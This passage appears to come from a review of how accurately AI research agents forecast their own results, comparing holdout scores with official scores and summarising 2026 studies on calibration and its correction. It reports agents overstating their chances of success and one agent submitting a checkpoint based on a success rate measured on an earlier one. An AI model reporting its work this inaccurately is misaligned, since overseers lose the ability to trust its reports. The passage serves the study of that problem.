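| Claude Opus 5 | 117 tasks, used only after training | last step | 51.7% |

Zhou and colleagues comment that "selection does not obviously matter", because Opus 5 submitted its last step and scored within noise of the other two agents. This is weak evidence, since each agent had one run and its own training method. Nobody can calculate the selection gaps for Opus 5.5 and Sol without official scores for the checkpoints they did not choose. Their holdouts were also small. At a success rate of 60 per cent, the standard error is 6.5 points with 56 tasks and 9.6 with 26, although comparing checkpoints on the same tasks reduces the noise.

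Opus 5's check is more informative as a forecast. The untrained model solved 40 of the 117 held-out tasks, and the final model solved 79, or 68 per cent. The final model also solved 68 per cent of the development tasks (50 of 73), so the holdout predicted performance on similar tasks almost exactly. But its official score implies that it solved only about 35 of the 100 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 33 for the untrained model. The agent measured a 33-point improvement on its own holdout, while its official score rose by 13.

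A holdout also helps only if the agent keeps track of which model it measured. MiniMax M3, running in Claude Code, submitted a checkpoint because of a 50 per cent success rate it had measured on the previous checkpoint.

### Forecasts in other studies

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight series that might predict them. Each agent built a forecasting model and stated the probability that it would beat the historical average over the next 360 months, which the agent couldn't see. Every column of the table except the last covers only the runs in which the agent concluded that its model would beat the average. The last column shows how often agents reached that conclusion when none of the series had predictive value.

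| Agent | Mean stated probability | Share that won | Predicted a win with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 41% | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 48% | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66% | 35% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% | 35% |

A conventional statistical test, corrected for the number of predictors it tried, found a signal in 8 per cent of the samples that had none. Liu then told the three commercial agents to predict a win only if the evidence was significant at the 5 per cent level after allowing for every model they had tried. False positives fell to between 0 and 3 per cent. But when a weak signal was present, Opus's detection rate fell from 74 to 45 per cent and Sol's from 59 to 6 per cent. Opus's lower rate is about the same as that of a conventional test with the same false-positive rate, but Sol seems to have become too cautious.

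Forecasts of a numerical score have similar problems. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) examined 63 reports in which agents predicted how closely their rankings would match experimental results. The agents overestimated the match, and their forecasts were almost unrelated to their actual scores (correlation 0.13). They had typically varied the weights in their chosen formula without testing whether the formula predicted the experimental results at all.

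In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents recorded a predicted range for each algorithm's score before its evaluation. Between 32 and 61 per cent of scores fell inside the predicted range, depending on the version of the system, and most of the others fell below it. The predictions did not improve during a run, even though the agents had a record of their earlier ones, so feedback alone may not be enough to correct the bias.

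Agents can be underconfident as well as overconfident. In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed experiments and forecast specific outcomes. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave probabilities that were too high, while those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. The agents' forecasts were not measurably better than those of a model that had read only the source paper and the experiment's registration.

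### Correcting the forecasts

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), models reviewed code changes written by agents built on the same model and estimated the chance that each change worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73 per cent, but only 35 per cent of the changes worked. The figures were 77 and 22 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who has past results can rescale an agent's forecasts to correct some of their errors, but not all.

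Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced GPT's calibration error, the average distance between stated probabilities and success rates, from 0.42 to 0.30. Rescaling the original answers reduced it to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the forecasts, and GPT's ROC AUC for telling working changes from broken ones was 0.58, barely better than chance. In OWE-Bench, by contrast, the estimates were far too high but ranked attempts fairly well. One likely reason is that the OWE-Bench agents could run their work on the provided cases, whereas the reviewers could only read the code.

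Training can also reduce overconfidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training a small Qwen model on the outcomes of its own attempts cut its calibration error from 0.42 to about 0.11 and its average stated confidence from 48 to 16 per cent.

The simplest way to correct an agent's score forecasts is to subtract its average past overestimate. On OWE-Bench, subtracting 21 points would remove the average error but leave large errors on individual tasks, because the gaps ranged from −3 to 70 points. A better correction would depend on how closely the validation cases resemble the hidden ones. Agents seem to judge this resemblance poorly, since they expected only about a fifth of the gap where the two sets were drawn the same way and about a quarter where they differed by design.
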